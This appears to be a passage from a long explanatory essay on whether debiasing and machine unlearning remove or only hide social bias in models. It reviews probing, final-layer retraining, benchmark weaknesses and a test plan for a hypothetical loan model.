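Suppose we want to send someone the genders of 1,000 people, and the receiver already has the model's internal numbers for each person. With no other help, each label costs one bit. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, a good code can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. The procedure sends the first 2% of the labels at full price, trains a probe on them, uses it to send the next batch, trains again on everything sent so far, and continues to the end. Compression is then

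C = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

If the probe reaches p = 0.9 right after the first 20 labels, the total is 20 + 980 × 0.152 ≈ 169 bits, and C is about 5.9. If it needs hundreds of examples to reach 0.9, C is lower, even though the final accuracy is the same. C is 1 when the probe doesn't help.

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) applied this measure to shortcuts in language tasks. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the answer is often yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first, so an ordinary model learns to rely on this overlap. The debiasing methods they tested train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then train the main model to focus on examples where the shortcut fails.

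The methods reduced bias in the models' answers. One of the best methods raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on sentences chosen so that the overlap misleads. But compression for the overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9, which means a probe could detect it more easily. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing, compression rose further. Compression for ordinary grammatical properties such as tense did not rise much, which suggests that the debiasing affected the shortcut in particular.

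Across seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, models that resisted the shortcut better usually had higher compression for it. The correlation was positive in six cases, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in one, at −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On one dataset, two methods improved the answers while lowering compression, so debiasing doesn't always raise compression.

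A model may need to detect a shortcut in order to resist it. "The lawyer thanked the banker" and "The banker thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, and a model that treats such pairs with caution has to detect the overlap first. Mendelson and Belinkov say that higher extractability is not necessarily bad, though they studied shortcuts in datasets, not social bias. If a lender adds points to southern applications to make up for unfair refusals, its model also has to contain the postcode, and a probe would find it easily.

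### Deleting biographies and retraining the last layer

The closest test of data removal is in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained RoBERTa, a language model with 120 million parameters, to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 biographies. In the original data, men far outnumbered women in some of the 28 occupations. For example, only 15% of the software engineers were women.

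The researchers changed the training data in three ways. Subsampling deletes biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats them to reach the same balance. Scrubbing keeps every biography but removes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs". After training, they froze the language model and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data.

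Subsampling is very close to exact unlearning because it trains the occupation model without the deleted records. Neither method would change RoBERTa's pretraining on general text.

The main measure uses the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the model labels correctly. For each occupation, Orgad and colleagues subtracted the men's rate from the women's, then calculated the correlation between these gaps and the percentage of women in each occupation. A value near 1 means the model tends to label women more accurately in mostly female jobs and men more accurately in mostly male ones. A value near 0 means the gaps don't follow this pattern.

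This correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women in each occupation, regardless of the gaps' overall size. If three occupations have 10%, 50% and 90% women, gaps of −10, 0 and 10 points give a correlation of 1, and so do gaps of −1, 0 and 1. The table therefore also gives the average gap size, which is the published total divided by 28.

| Training data | Correlation, before | Correlation, after retraining | Average gap, before | Average gap, after retraining | Compression of gender |
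|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points | 4.12 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points | 3.57 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points | 8.52 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points | 1.70 |

Subsampling cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 without any loss of accuracy, but training a new last layer raised it back to 0.70. The same retraining gave 0.78 for the untreated model, which was trained on the original data, so about five-sixths of the improvement disappeared. Measured by the average gap, about three-fifths disappeared. On one measure, the total difference in false positive rates, the subsampled model ended up slightly worse than the untreated one, at 0.081 against 0.073.

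The published figures conflict on another measure, sufficiency, which compares the true occupations of the men and women to whom the model gives the same label, much as predictive parity does for loans. A lower score is better. Subsampling reduced it from 9.45 to 1.22. After retraining, the main results table gives 1.32, which would mean the improvement lasted, but the appendix gives 8.37, close to the untreated model's 9.70. The appendix is probably right. Orgad and colleagues write that bias returned in all the models. Also, the main table's two neighbouring figures for scrubbing (2.56 and 0.81) nearly match standard deviations in the appendix (2.558 and 0.798), so someone seems to have copied the wrong numbers.

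Scrubbing held up better. The correlation hardly moved during retraining, but there was little to restore, because scrubbing had lowered it only from 0.76 to 0.70. Sufficiency is more informative. Scrubbing cut it by about half, to 4.93, and according to the appendix it was still only 5.24 after retraining, which is good evidence that scrubbing removed part of the bias rather than hid it.

A probe could still predict gender from the scrubbed biographies with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the originals. Orgad and colleagues found that some of the remaining words were proxies for gender. Even among nurses, words such as "midwife", "book" and "joining" were associated with women, and "emergency" and "forces" with men.

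The results were more encouraging on a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues compared the model's scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences and removing names reduced the difference from 6.63 points to 2.42. After retraining on the original data, the difference was 2.86 for this model and 6.07 for the untreated one. So a change to the training data can have a lasting effect on the earlier layers, although subsampling the biographies mostly didn't.

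Compression gave some indication of which improvements would last. Across individual occupation models, it explained only 5% of the variation in the main correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. With a different language model, DeBERTa, the figures were 2% and 12%. Compression can therefore help in choosing between debiasing methods, but it only weakly predicts how much bias will return in any one model.

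### Information the model never uses

Detecting a bias with a probe is weaker evidence that the bias remains in a model than restoring it through training. Orgad and colleagues applied their probe to an untrained RoBERTa with random weights. Its compression for gender, a measure of how easily the probe can extract gender, was 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original biographies. Most biographies contain "he" or "she", and even random weights preserve some trace of which word was there, so a probe's result means little without this kind of baseline.

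Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, ran the same kind of probe on the same biographies, using random baselines throughout. They tested several older language models and four ways of debiasing them. In BERT-large, the compression of gender in the final layer was 23.08. Pretraining the model from scratch on text with swapped genders reduced it to 11.98, but further training the finished model on such text reduced it only to 20.34. One method raised it slightly in a smaller model. Most of the debiased models still improved on at least two of three tests of their output.

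Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define bias as gender information that a probe can extract more easily than from a random network. By that definition, Model 2 is biased even though gender has no effect on its answers. The definition may be useful as a warning, but a translation program would also count as biased for keeping track of whether to write "he" or "she".

To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answers change. Karvonen and Marks moved the activations for race and gender to a midpoint, and differences in interview rates shrank. In Model 2, the same edit would not change the answers until someone retrained the last layer.

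### What the retraining test needs as a control

Restoration is stronger evidence than a probe's reading, but training on biased data can put a bias into a model that never had one. Model 2 may have its second number because it was once biased and an engineer set the weight on gender to 0, or because it learned to recognise gender from general text and was never trained on biased job data. Final-layer retraining produces the same 80% and 20% in both cases, so it can't show whether Model 2 was ever biased.

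For comparison, Orgad and colleagues took the original RoBERTa, which had never trained on the occupation task, and added a last layer trained on the unbalanced biographies. The correlation was 0.84, higher than the 0.70 of the subsampled model after retraining. The bias that returned in the subsampled model was therefore no stronger than the bias the same data would have produced in an untouched language model.

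When they trained the last layer on the subsampled biographies instead, the untouched model's correlation was only 0.16. Its earlier layers had not changed, so all of the improvement came from the last layer. This is a real example of Model 2, and it shows that a good score can be poor evidence about the rest of a network. The same problem applies to last-layer updates such as those in the main tests of Fast Model Debias.

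A control can mislead if it learns the new task less well than the debiased model. In Jeoung and Diesner's experiment, the gender association in a debiased BERT rose to 1.963 after training on comments labelled by gender, while the association in an ordinary BERT given the same training fell from 0.931 to −0.268, which was not significantly different from zero. This difference does not establish that debiasing made the model more vulnerable, because the ordinary model reached only 57.0% accuracy on the new task, compared with 74.7% for the debiased one, and may have learned less about gender from the comments. When both models trained on a different set of comments, about toxic language, they reached similar accuracy and ended with similar associations, 0.597 and 0.558.

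The most convincing test would be to train the model further, after unlearning, on data that doesn't contain the bias, such as balanced biographies or arithmetic problems. If a stereotype returns, the new data can't have taught it. *Beyond Forgetting* cites two studies in which training on unrelated tasks brought back knowledge that a language model had supposedly forgotten. Whether stereotypes return in the same way is an open question.

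### Tests of unlearned models in 2025 and 2026

Few studies seem to have applied probes or retraining to models debiased by unlearning. The scores near 50 for BiasUnlearn, for instance, come from the models' output. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent test. It removed stereotypes from language models and then trained the models for other decisions.

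The stereotype test uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "women" and "men". The unlearning method makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely, and penalizes the squared difference between the two probabilities. Without this penalty, the smaller models, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, switched to giving the opposite answer with near certainty.

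They then froze each language model and trained a new last layer on ordinary records written out as text. The new layer predicted income from the Adult data, employment from US census data, or credit risk from German Credit. The table shows the stereotype gap and the demographic parity gap between men and women, before and after unlearning.

| | Llama-3.1 8B, before | Llama-3.1 8B, after | Gemma-2 2B, before | Gemma-2 2B, after |
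|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype gap | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.614 | 0.092 |
| Parity gap, Adult | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.301 |
| Parity gap, employment | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Parity gap, German Credit | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.067 |

Arzaghi and colleagues emphasise that fairness improved in most comparisons and that the improvements were statistically significant overall. When they trained LoRA adapters instead of only a last layer, 23 of 27 fairness figures improved. But these gains were far smaller than the change in the stereotype gap. On the Adult data, unlearning removed about nine-tenths of Llama's stereotype gap but only about one-hundredth of its parity gap.

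Most of the parity gap probably comes from the new training data, so we can't conclude that the stereotype was hidden in Llama and came back. The Adult records state each person's sex and contain many more men than women with high incomes. A plain logistic regression, with no language model involved, had a parity gap of 0.326 on the same task. The experiment does show that unlearning stereotypes gives little protection against bias in an income model built on the unlearned model.

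The 2026 studies give mixed evidence on whether unlearning removes a bias or only hides it. The best evidence that it can sometimes remove one is the drop in probe accuracy that Kwon and colleagues found after gradient ascent. This evidence is limited because they were trying to remove a class of pictures, not the background shortcut. Their linear probe would also miss information stored nonlinearly, as with the four points whose two coordinates reveal gender only when multiplied.

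*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* found that unlearning moved bias instead of removing it. After CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had unlearned one group of people defined by age and gender, it mostly classified that group's photographs as the other group of the same gender. In CLIP's internal space, young women are closer to old women (a similarity of 0.945, where 1 means the same direction) than to young men (0.885). Unlearning stopped the model from using one label but didn't change the arrangement of faces by gender that had produced it.

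Language models may behave similarly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal representations of the same text before and after it unlearned sensitive facts. The representations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end, and the paper concludes that the earlier layers' encoding of the facts is largely intact. The study tested facts, not stereotypes, and high similarity doesn't prove that every detail survives. But if bias unlearning also acts mainly on the late layers, a new final layer attached to an earlier one could recover much of the suppressed bias.

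### Where the first premise fails

Some models fail the output tests. After subsampling, the occupation model still had an average gap of 5.7 points between men and women, and the stereotyped pattern was weaker but still present. A bias that ordinary tests still find is neither removed nor hidden, and the first step is to report it.

The choice of test also matters. Scrubbing barely reduced bias as measured by the main correlation, but halved it as measured by sufficiency. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have missed the one change to the biographies that lasted. A model can also pass because the test is weak, in which case anyone with a better test could find the bias without examining the model's internals.

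### When a hidden bias matters in use

Whether the third premise holds depends on what people do with the model. Suppose a hospital uses Model 2 to sort biographies and never changes it. Its weight on gender stays at 0, so the hidden information can't affect anyone. For this hospital, Model 2 is as good as Model 1, and removing the information would bring no benefit. The third model, whose two effects cancel, is less safe even when frozen, because an incomplete biography is enough to bring the bias back.

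But if the hospital updates the model each month with its own hiring records, the last layer trains on data in which most surgeons are men, and Model 2 moves towards the 80% and 20% even if nobody intends it. Companies also commonly add a new last layer for their own task to a language model that someone else has debiased, which is nearly the same as the retraining test. Orgad and colleagues warn about this use in particular, since the new owner may rely on the earlier debiasing and not check again.

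A search engine for candidates may have no last layer that ignores gender, because such systems, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar point out, retrieve documents by comparing the internal representations directly. Suppose the hospital uses Model 2's two numbers to look for people who resemble its present surgeons, 80% of whom are men. If a typical surgeon's first number is 1, the average surgeon is at (1, 0.6). A male surgeon at (1, 1) is 0.4 away from that point and an equally qualified woman at (1, −1) is 1.6 away, although the classifier that uses the same numbers treats them identically. A man at (0, 1), whose biography fits nursing as well as surgery, is about 1.1 away, so the search ranks him above the woman.

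The right check therefore depends on how the model will be used. A lender with a frozen model mainly needs to test it on kinds of applications the model hasn't seen, such as those with missing fields. A company that searches by similarity should probe the model's representations and compare the rankings of matched candidates. A company that plans to retrain should do a trial run on its own data with both the debiased model and an untreated one, and measure the gap between groups in each before deploying either.

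## What standard fairness tests miss

Most debiasing studies judge a model by an approval ratio or its score on a published benchmark. Both average over many people or questions, so a model can reach the ideal average while treating individuals very unequally.

### Approval ratios and the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, the 80% threshold that the invented lender failed, comes from US employment law. Suppose the lender adopts a new model that uses each applicant's group as an input. It approves 70% of applicants who live where most of their group lives, and 20% of other applicants.

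| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in North | 280 of 400 (70%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Approvals in South | 20 of 100 (20%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| All approvals | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The ratio is exactly 1, although switching any applicant's group would change their chance of getting a loan by 50 percentage points. Comparing the groups within each postcode reveals the problem, but the rule doesn't require that comparison.

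The rule also uses only approval rates. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 73% of the other, the ratio is 0.81 and the lender passes, even though it refuses the second group 2.7 times as often.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on mortgage decisions, using 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each model every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's income level and minority share, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The table shows one of the larger gaps for each model, with the approval ratio calculated from the denial rates.

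| Model | Comparison | Denied, minority neighbourhood | Denied, white neighbourhood | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 54.7% | 34.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 50.4% | 37.3% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Black, New York | 68.7% | 62.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Black, Illinois | 49.8% | 47.5% | 0.96 |

Qwen passes the four-fifths rule here, even though the neighbourhood alone raised its denial rate by 6.2 points. Mistral's decisions were almost equal, but when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons. A longer list is a burden because refused applicants have to deal with those reasons before they reapply. The differences may be small, though, since the largest for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.46 reasons against 2.27.

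Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. It even widened the disparity in how often they gave the reason "Other", which is hard for an applicant to contest. Since real lenders had refused all these applications, the results may not hold for stronger applicants. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share, so the models didn't have to infer it.

### Individual predictions behind a group average

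In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present a tool that trains a small neural network on a dataset, then alters each person's protected attributes to see how the predictions change. On the German Credit dataset, they report an approval ratio of 0.94, well above the threshold, yet the tool flagged all 200 test customers as discriminated against. They conclude that group tests and individual tests can give different results.

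That is true, but their formula doesn't show it for German Credit. The tool averages a person's predicted probability over all the altered versions, calls the result p, and computes the entropy in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula measures how uncertain the average prediction is, not how much the predictions differ when an applicant's group is changed. It flags anyone who scores above 0.1 bits, which covers every average prediction between about 1.3% and 98.7%. The original loan model doesn't use group as an input, so changing an applicant's group doesn't change the prediction. The formula still gives 0.72 bits for a northerner and 0.97 for a southerner, and it flags all 1,000 applicants.

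According to the printed formula, the ratio of 0.94 is also an average over individual customers rather than a group figure. For each customer, the formula divides the lowest prediction by the highest as age and sex vary. An average of 0.94 means that the predictions changed little with age and sex, and only 3.5% of customers had ratios that violated the 80% rule. The network seems to have been mostly unsure, as it was right 68.5% of the time on a dataset where 70% of customers are good risks.

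The results for a Portuguese bank's marketing data are a better example of a hidden individual effect. The average gap between groups was 0.000, but for 42.2% of the people tested, changing their age or marital status shifted the predicted probability enough to violate the 80% rule. The groups looked equal because the network predicted "no" for nearly everyone. The differences could matter if the bank used the probabilities to decide whom to call first, although they may be small, since a fall from 2% to 1.5% breaks the rule.

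### Benchmark scores that cancel out

The stereotype score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, ideally 50, counts a model's preferences without measuring their strength. Here are three possible models on a test of 100 items:

| Probability the model gives the stereotype, out of the two options | Score | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item, with ties broken at random | about 50 | 0 points |
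| 99% on half the items, 1% on the other half | 50 | 49 points |
| 51% on every item | 100 | 1 point |

The second model gets a perfect score even though it overwhelmingly favors either the stereotype or its opposite on every item, while the third gets the worst possible score with almost no preference. StereoSet's combined score doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the language score by a term that depends only on how close the stereotype score is to 50. Reporting the average distance from an even split, shown in the last column, would distinguish all three models.

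Scores on small categories are noisy. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs in nine categories, with about 105 on religion, judging by the published scores. A model with no preference would score between 40 and 60 on those pairs about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a religion score of 52.38 for Llama3-8B after unlearning, which is compatible with no bias and also with a true score of 60.

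Even a precise score on these tests would show only which sentences a model rates as likely. When Arzaghi and colleagues used unlearning to remove Llama's stereotypes, the gap in its income predictions hardly changed.

BBQ is closer to a decision because the model has to answer questions about people. For the ambiguous ones, where the right answer is "unknown", Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, give the bias score as

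S = (1 − accuracy) × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to the other ten. Its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Another model never answers "unknown" and picks the stereotyped person 55 times, so its score is 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. The first rarely guesses but always follows the stereotype when it does, while the second guesses almost at random.

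A model can also score zero by answering "unknown" to everything. BBQ's other questions, where the text does contain the answer, should reveal this. But Vedula and colleagues exclude "unknown" answers when calculating accuracy on those questions, so their version would miss a model that had only become evasive. This may have happened to Llama in Zhang and colleagues' rerun of BiasUnlearn.

### When the remedy uses the test's own data

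BiasUnlearn trains on 12,562 StereoSet items and is tested on 4,232 others. The two sets share a format and a source, and the training directly lowers the probability of the kind of sentence that the test counts. A better score may therefore partly reflect training for this particular test, though some of the reduction in bias may be real.

Liu and colleagues can reply that the model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Llama3-8B's race score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 59.12 to 50.31, even though CrowS-Pairs has a different format from StereoSet and defines race by skin colour rather than nationality. This reply is weakened because the CrowS-Pairs scores come from a different point in training than the StereoSet scores. If a score drifts from 60 down to 45 during training, some saved version will be close to 50, and picking that version afterwards makes the result look better than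 it would on a test that played no part in the choice.

The other benchmarks are better evidence because they tested the same version of the model as StereoSet. On BBQ, Liu and colleagues report a clear reduction in bias, though bias scores remained much higher on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones. On FairMT-Bench, a set of longer conversations, the share of biased replies from the instruction-tuned Llama fell from 68% to 45% for gender, from 56% to 32% for race and from 58% to 28% for religion, not counting refusals to answer. Training on StereoSet therefore had wider benefits, but a model with a nearly perfect StereoSet score still gave biased replies in 28% to 45% of these conversations.

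### The same stereotype in different words

"Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) measures how much such a change of framing affects a model's bias. Its framing disparity is the bias score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording. The BBQ benchmark already contains questions with each wording, such as "Who has a good memory?" and "Who has trouble remembering things?", but the usual score combines them and so doesn't show the disparity.

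They tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, bias was on average twice as large under negative wording, and up to four times as large in some categories. These are the scores for questions about disability, where 100 would mean that the model always gave the stereotyped answer:

| Model | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −13.3 | 28.1 | 7.4 |
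| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.1 | 43.7 | 30.4 |

The two Llama models have nearly the same average, but the smaller one has a gap of 41 points and the larger one a gap of 12.

Part of this gap may come from a tendency to name the disabled person whatever the question, rather than from stereotypes. The stereotyped answer is the disabled person in the negative questions and the other person in the positive ones. A model with this tendency would therefore get a high score on the negative questions and a negative score on the positive ones, which is the pattern in the smaller Llama. Averaging the scores cancels the tendency, so the average is useful for measuring stereotypes. The separate scores still matter because someone using the model will ask the question in only one way.

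The direction of the effect depends on the task. Lim and colleagues also took 52 prompts that invite stereotyped replies, wrote an opposite version of each and added paraphrases. On these prompts, the models gave more harmful replies to the positive wording (for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.3% compared with 3.2%), apparently because that wording made the stereotype harder to recognise.

In a third test, the models made yes-or-no decisions about people, and each group's score was the difference between its log-odds of a favourable outcome and men's. Gemma-3-12B favoured non-binary people under positive wording (0.215) and disfavoured them under negative wording (−0.247), so the average of −0.016 makes the model look almost perfectly fair.

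On BBQ, existing prompts for reducing bias lowered average bias and narrowed the framing gap, but they sometimes worsened the results on the decision task. Lim and colleagues' method has the model answer, reword the question in the opposite framing, write itself a guideline and revise the answer. It cut the BBQ gap by 92% on average but requires four calls to the model per question. The improvement was uneven, and for Llama-3.1-8B on gender, the gap shrank only from 3.9 points to 2.5.

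Unlearning that appears to succeed on one set of questions can also fail on another. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden* (2026) reports that models which seemed to have forgotten facts on a standard test still produced them when questioned differently. This is a reason to test debiased models in the same way, but it doesn't show that their biases return, because the facts in the study were about fictional authors.

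### Text with learners' errors

The standard benchmarks are in fluent English, though many users of language models write with mistakes. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) added determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors to three benchmarks, in the proportions found in real learners' writing. The errors changed up to 30% of the words, while learners typically make errors in 10% to 20%.

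One benchmark was WinoBias, where the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. Bias is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit a gender stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict it. Both sentences in a pair received identical errors. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Bias, no errors | Bias, 10% errors | Bias, 30% errors | Accuracy lost at 30%, stereotyped | Accuracy lost at 30%, contrary |
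|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 16.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

The last two columns suggest that bias grows because the models fall back on the stereotype when errors obscure a sentence, rather than guessing at random. The stereotype gives the right answer for one kind of sentence and the wrong answer for the other. In its written reasoning about a carpenter who helped a housekeeper, Mistral correctly identified the housekeeper as the man. After errors were added, it chose the carpenter instead, reasoning that housekeepers are typically women. Preposition errors did the most harm, probably because prepositions carry so much information about who did what to whom.

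At an error rate of 10%, bias rose by only one to three points. The effect was less regular on BBQ. It was also weaker and less consistent for race and religion than for gender. On a test of who should receive a benefit, the models already favoured women, and errors made most of them favour women more. The errors were artificial, and real learners' writing also differs in other ways, such as word order.

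Marcuzzi and colleagues then trained Llama on a different set of pronoun puzzles containing errors, after removing anything related to gender or to WinoBias's occupations. The errors no longer increased Llama's bias on BBQ, and they increased it less on WinoBias. This training didn't involve stereotypes, so at least some of the added bias came from poor comprehension, which unlearning a stereotype wouldn't fix.

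### Bias when nobody names the group

Developers can train a model to be careful whenever a prompt mentions race or religion. Vedula and colleagues tested whether models are also careful when a prompt only hints at a group. They replaced group labels in BBQ with characteristics, so that "Muslim" became "prays namaz" and "old" became "has wrinkles". They kept the 60 of 140 candidate hints that human annotators reliably linked to the intended group. The table covers questions where the right answer is "unknown".

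| Model | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, group hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 0.05 | 0.31 | 87% | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 | 98% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 | 97% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 | 89% | 42% |

When the hints were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open models' accuracy stayed at 93% or higher, so the question format didn't cause the drop. Bias was highest for caste, at 0.60 in the open models, and lowest for gender, the most studied kind. Race is missing because annotators didn't agree on any hint for it.

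The bias score alone can reveal little about how a model behaves. GPT-5-mini had similar scores with named groups and with hints, even though it behaved very differently. With named groups it seldom guessed, but nearly all its guesses must have followed the stereotype to produce a score of 0.12. With hints it guessed on 58% of the questions, and only somewhat more than half of those guesses were stereotyped. These figures are rough because the commercial models answered only a few hundred questions.

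Dialect can also hint at race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt stated their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had further training on human feedback. That training had apparently taught them what to say about a named group, so they would have done well on a test that names the group.

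*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The tweets in each pair had the same intended meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard American English. The models rated the tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and laziness. The ratings favoured the standard version, and the difference was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates after a developer has tested it on one candidate at a time.

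Training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings reduced the disparity for several traits when the model rated tweets alone, but not consistently when it compared the versions side by side. The side-by-side comparison may exaggerate the problem in practice, because two tweets that differ only in dialect draw attention to the dialect, while real applications differ in many ways. Paid workers also translated the originals into the standard versions, and they may have written more carefully than the people who posted the originals.

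Another study found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, since Hofmann's prompts named a race and the other study's prompts named a dialect. Either way, testing a model with prompts that name the group can't replace testing it with prompts that don't.

An association is not always a bias. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a Dutch street variety with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and Papiamento. They adapted a psychological test of implicit associations by having models match words to groups of people instead of measuring reaction times. Like the 83 human participants, the models linked Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and the link was stronger in larger and newer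 models.

Straattaal developed in migrant communities, so a model that is good at Dutch should associate it with them. The result shows that the vocabulary of an application letter can be a proxy for migration background, like the postcode, and that better models may be better at detecting it. It doesn't show that the models rate Straattaal speakers lower.

### A test plan for the loan model

Suppose the lender now uses a small neural network that reads the whole application form. The lender's engineers have applied unlearning to the 100 southern refusals that a review found unjust, and they want to know whether it worked.

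They should begin by training a reference model from scratch on corrected data, with those 100 refusals relabelled as approvals. In the simple postcode model, the gap between the groups was 24 points before correction, 18 after deletion and 12 after retraining on the corrected data. Training the reference several times with different random starts shows how much the gap varies by chance.

Both models should then assess applicants whose records nobody used for training, for choosing the forget set or for deciding when to stop. The sample has to be large, because with 500 applicants per group, chance can move a 12-point gap by almost 6 points either way, which makes it hard to distinguish from an 18-point gap. With 5,000 per group, the margin is below 2 points. Giving both models the same applicants also reduces noise in the comparison. Some of the forms should have missing fields or learners'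 errors, because real forms will.

The corrected postcode model would pass the four-fifths rule, with an approval ratio of about 0.84, while the model after deletion would fail, with a ratio of about 0.76. But no single measure is enough, so the lender should also compare approval rates within each postcode and income band, approval rates among people who would repay, and the reasons for refusals. For individuals, it should average the absolute differences from the reference so that opposite errors don't cancel.

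Proxies need to be tested together, because changing them one at a time can miss bias. Suppose the form contains a postcode, a branch and a telephone area code, and the network approves 80% of applicants when at least two of these indicate the North and 40% otherwise. If all three of an applicant's entries indicate the South, changing any one has no effect, but changing all three raises the chance of approval from 40% to 80%. As in the mortgage study, the lender should take the new entries from a real neighbourhood that is otherwise similar, so that the altered form remains believable.

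Finally, the engineers should try final-layer retraining on the original decisions, with the reference network as the control. The table assumes that the network's reference gap is also 12 points.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The gap is 12 points on old applicants but larger on fresh ones | The repair fits the old test and doesn't generalise |
| The gap is 18 points on fresh applicants | The model may have forgotten the unjust refusals, but it hasn't learned that those people deserved loans |
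| The gap is close to zero | The update went beyond the staff's mistakes and changed the lending policy |
| The overall gap matches the reference, but rates within postcodes or income bands don't | Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average |
| Changing all the location entries moves approvals by 40 points, against 20 in the reference | The old bias remains and works through a combination of proxies |
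| After final-layer retraining, the gap grows more than in the reference | The earlier layers still make the old bias easier to relearn |
| After final-layer retraining, both gaps grow equally | The old decisions taught both models the bias, so this check finds nothing left over from before |
| The model matches the reference on every check | It behaves, as far as these tests can tell, as if the staff had decided correctly |

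Training the reference model takes as much computation as the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. The lender could run the full comparison once to find out whether its method works, then use the checks that need less computation after later updates. A reference is harder to produce for a large language model because nobody has a corrected version of its training text. Its developers can still test it with new questions, varied wording and indirect cues, and compare how the treated and untreated models respond to further training.
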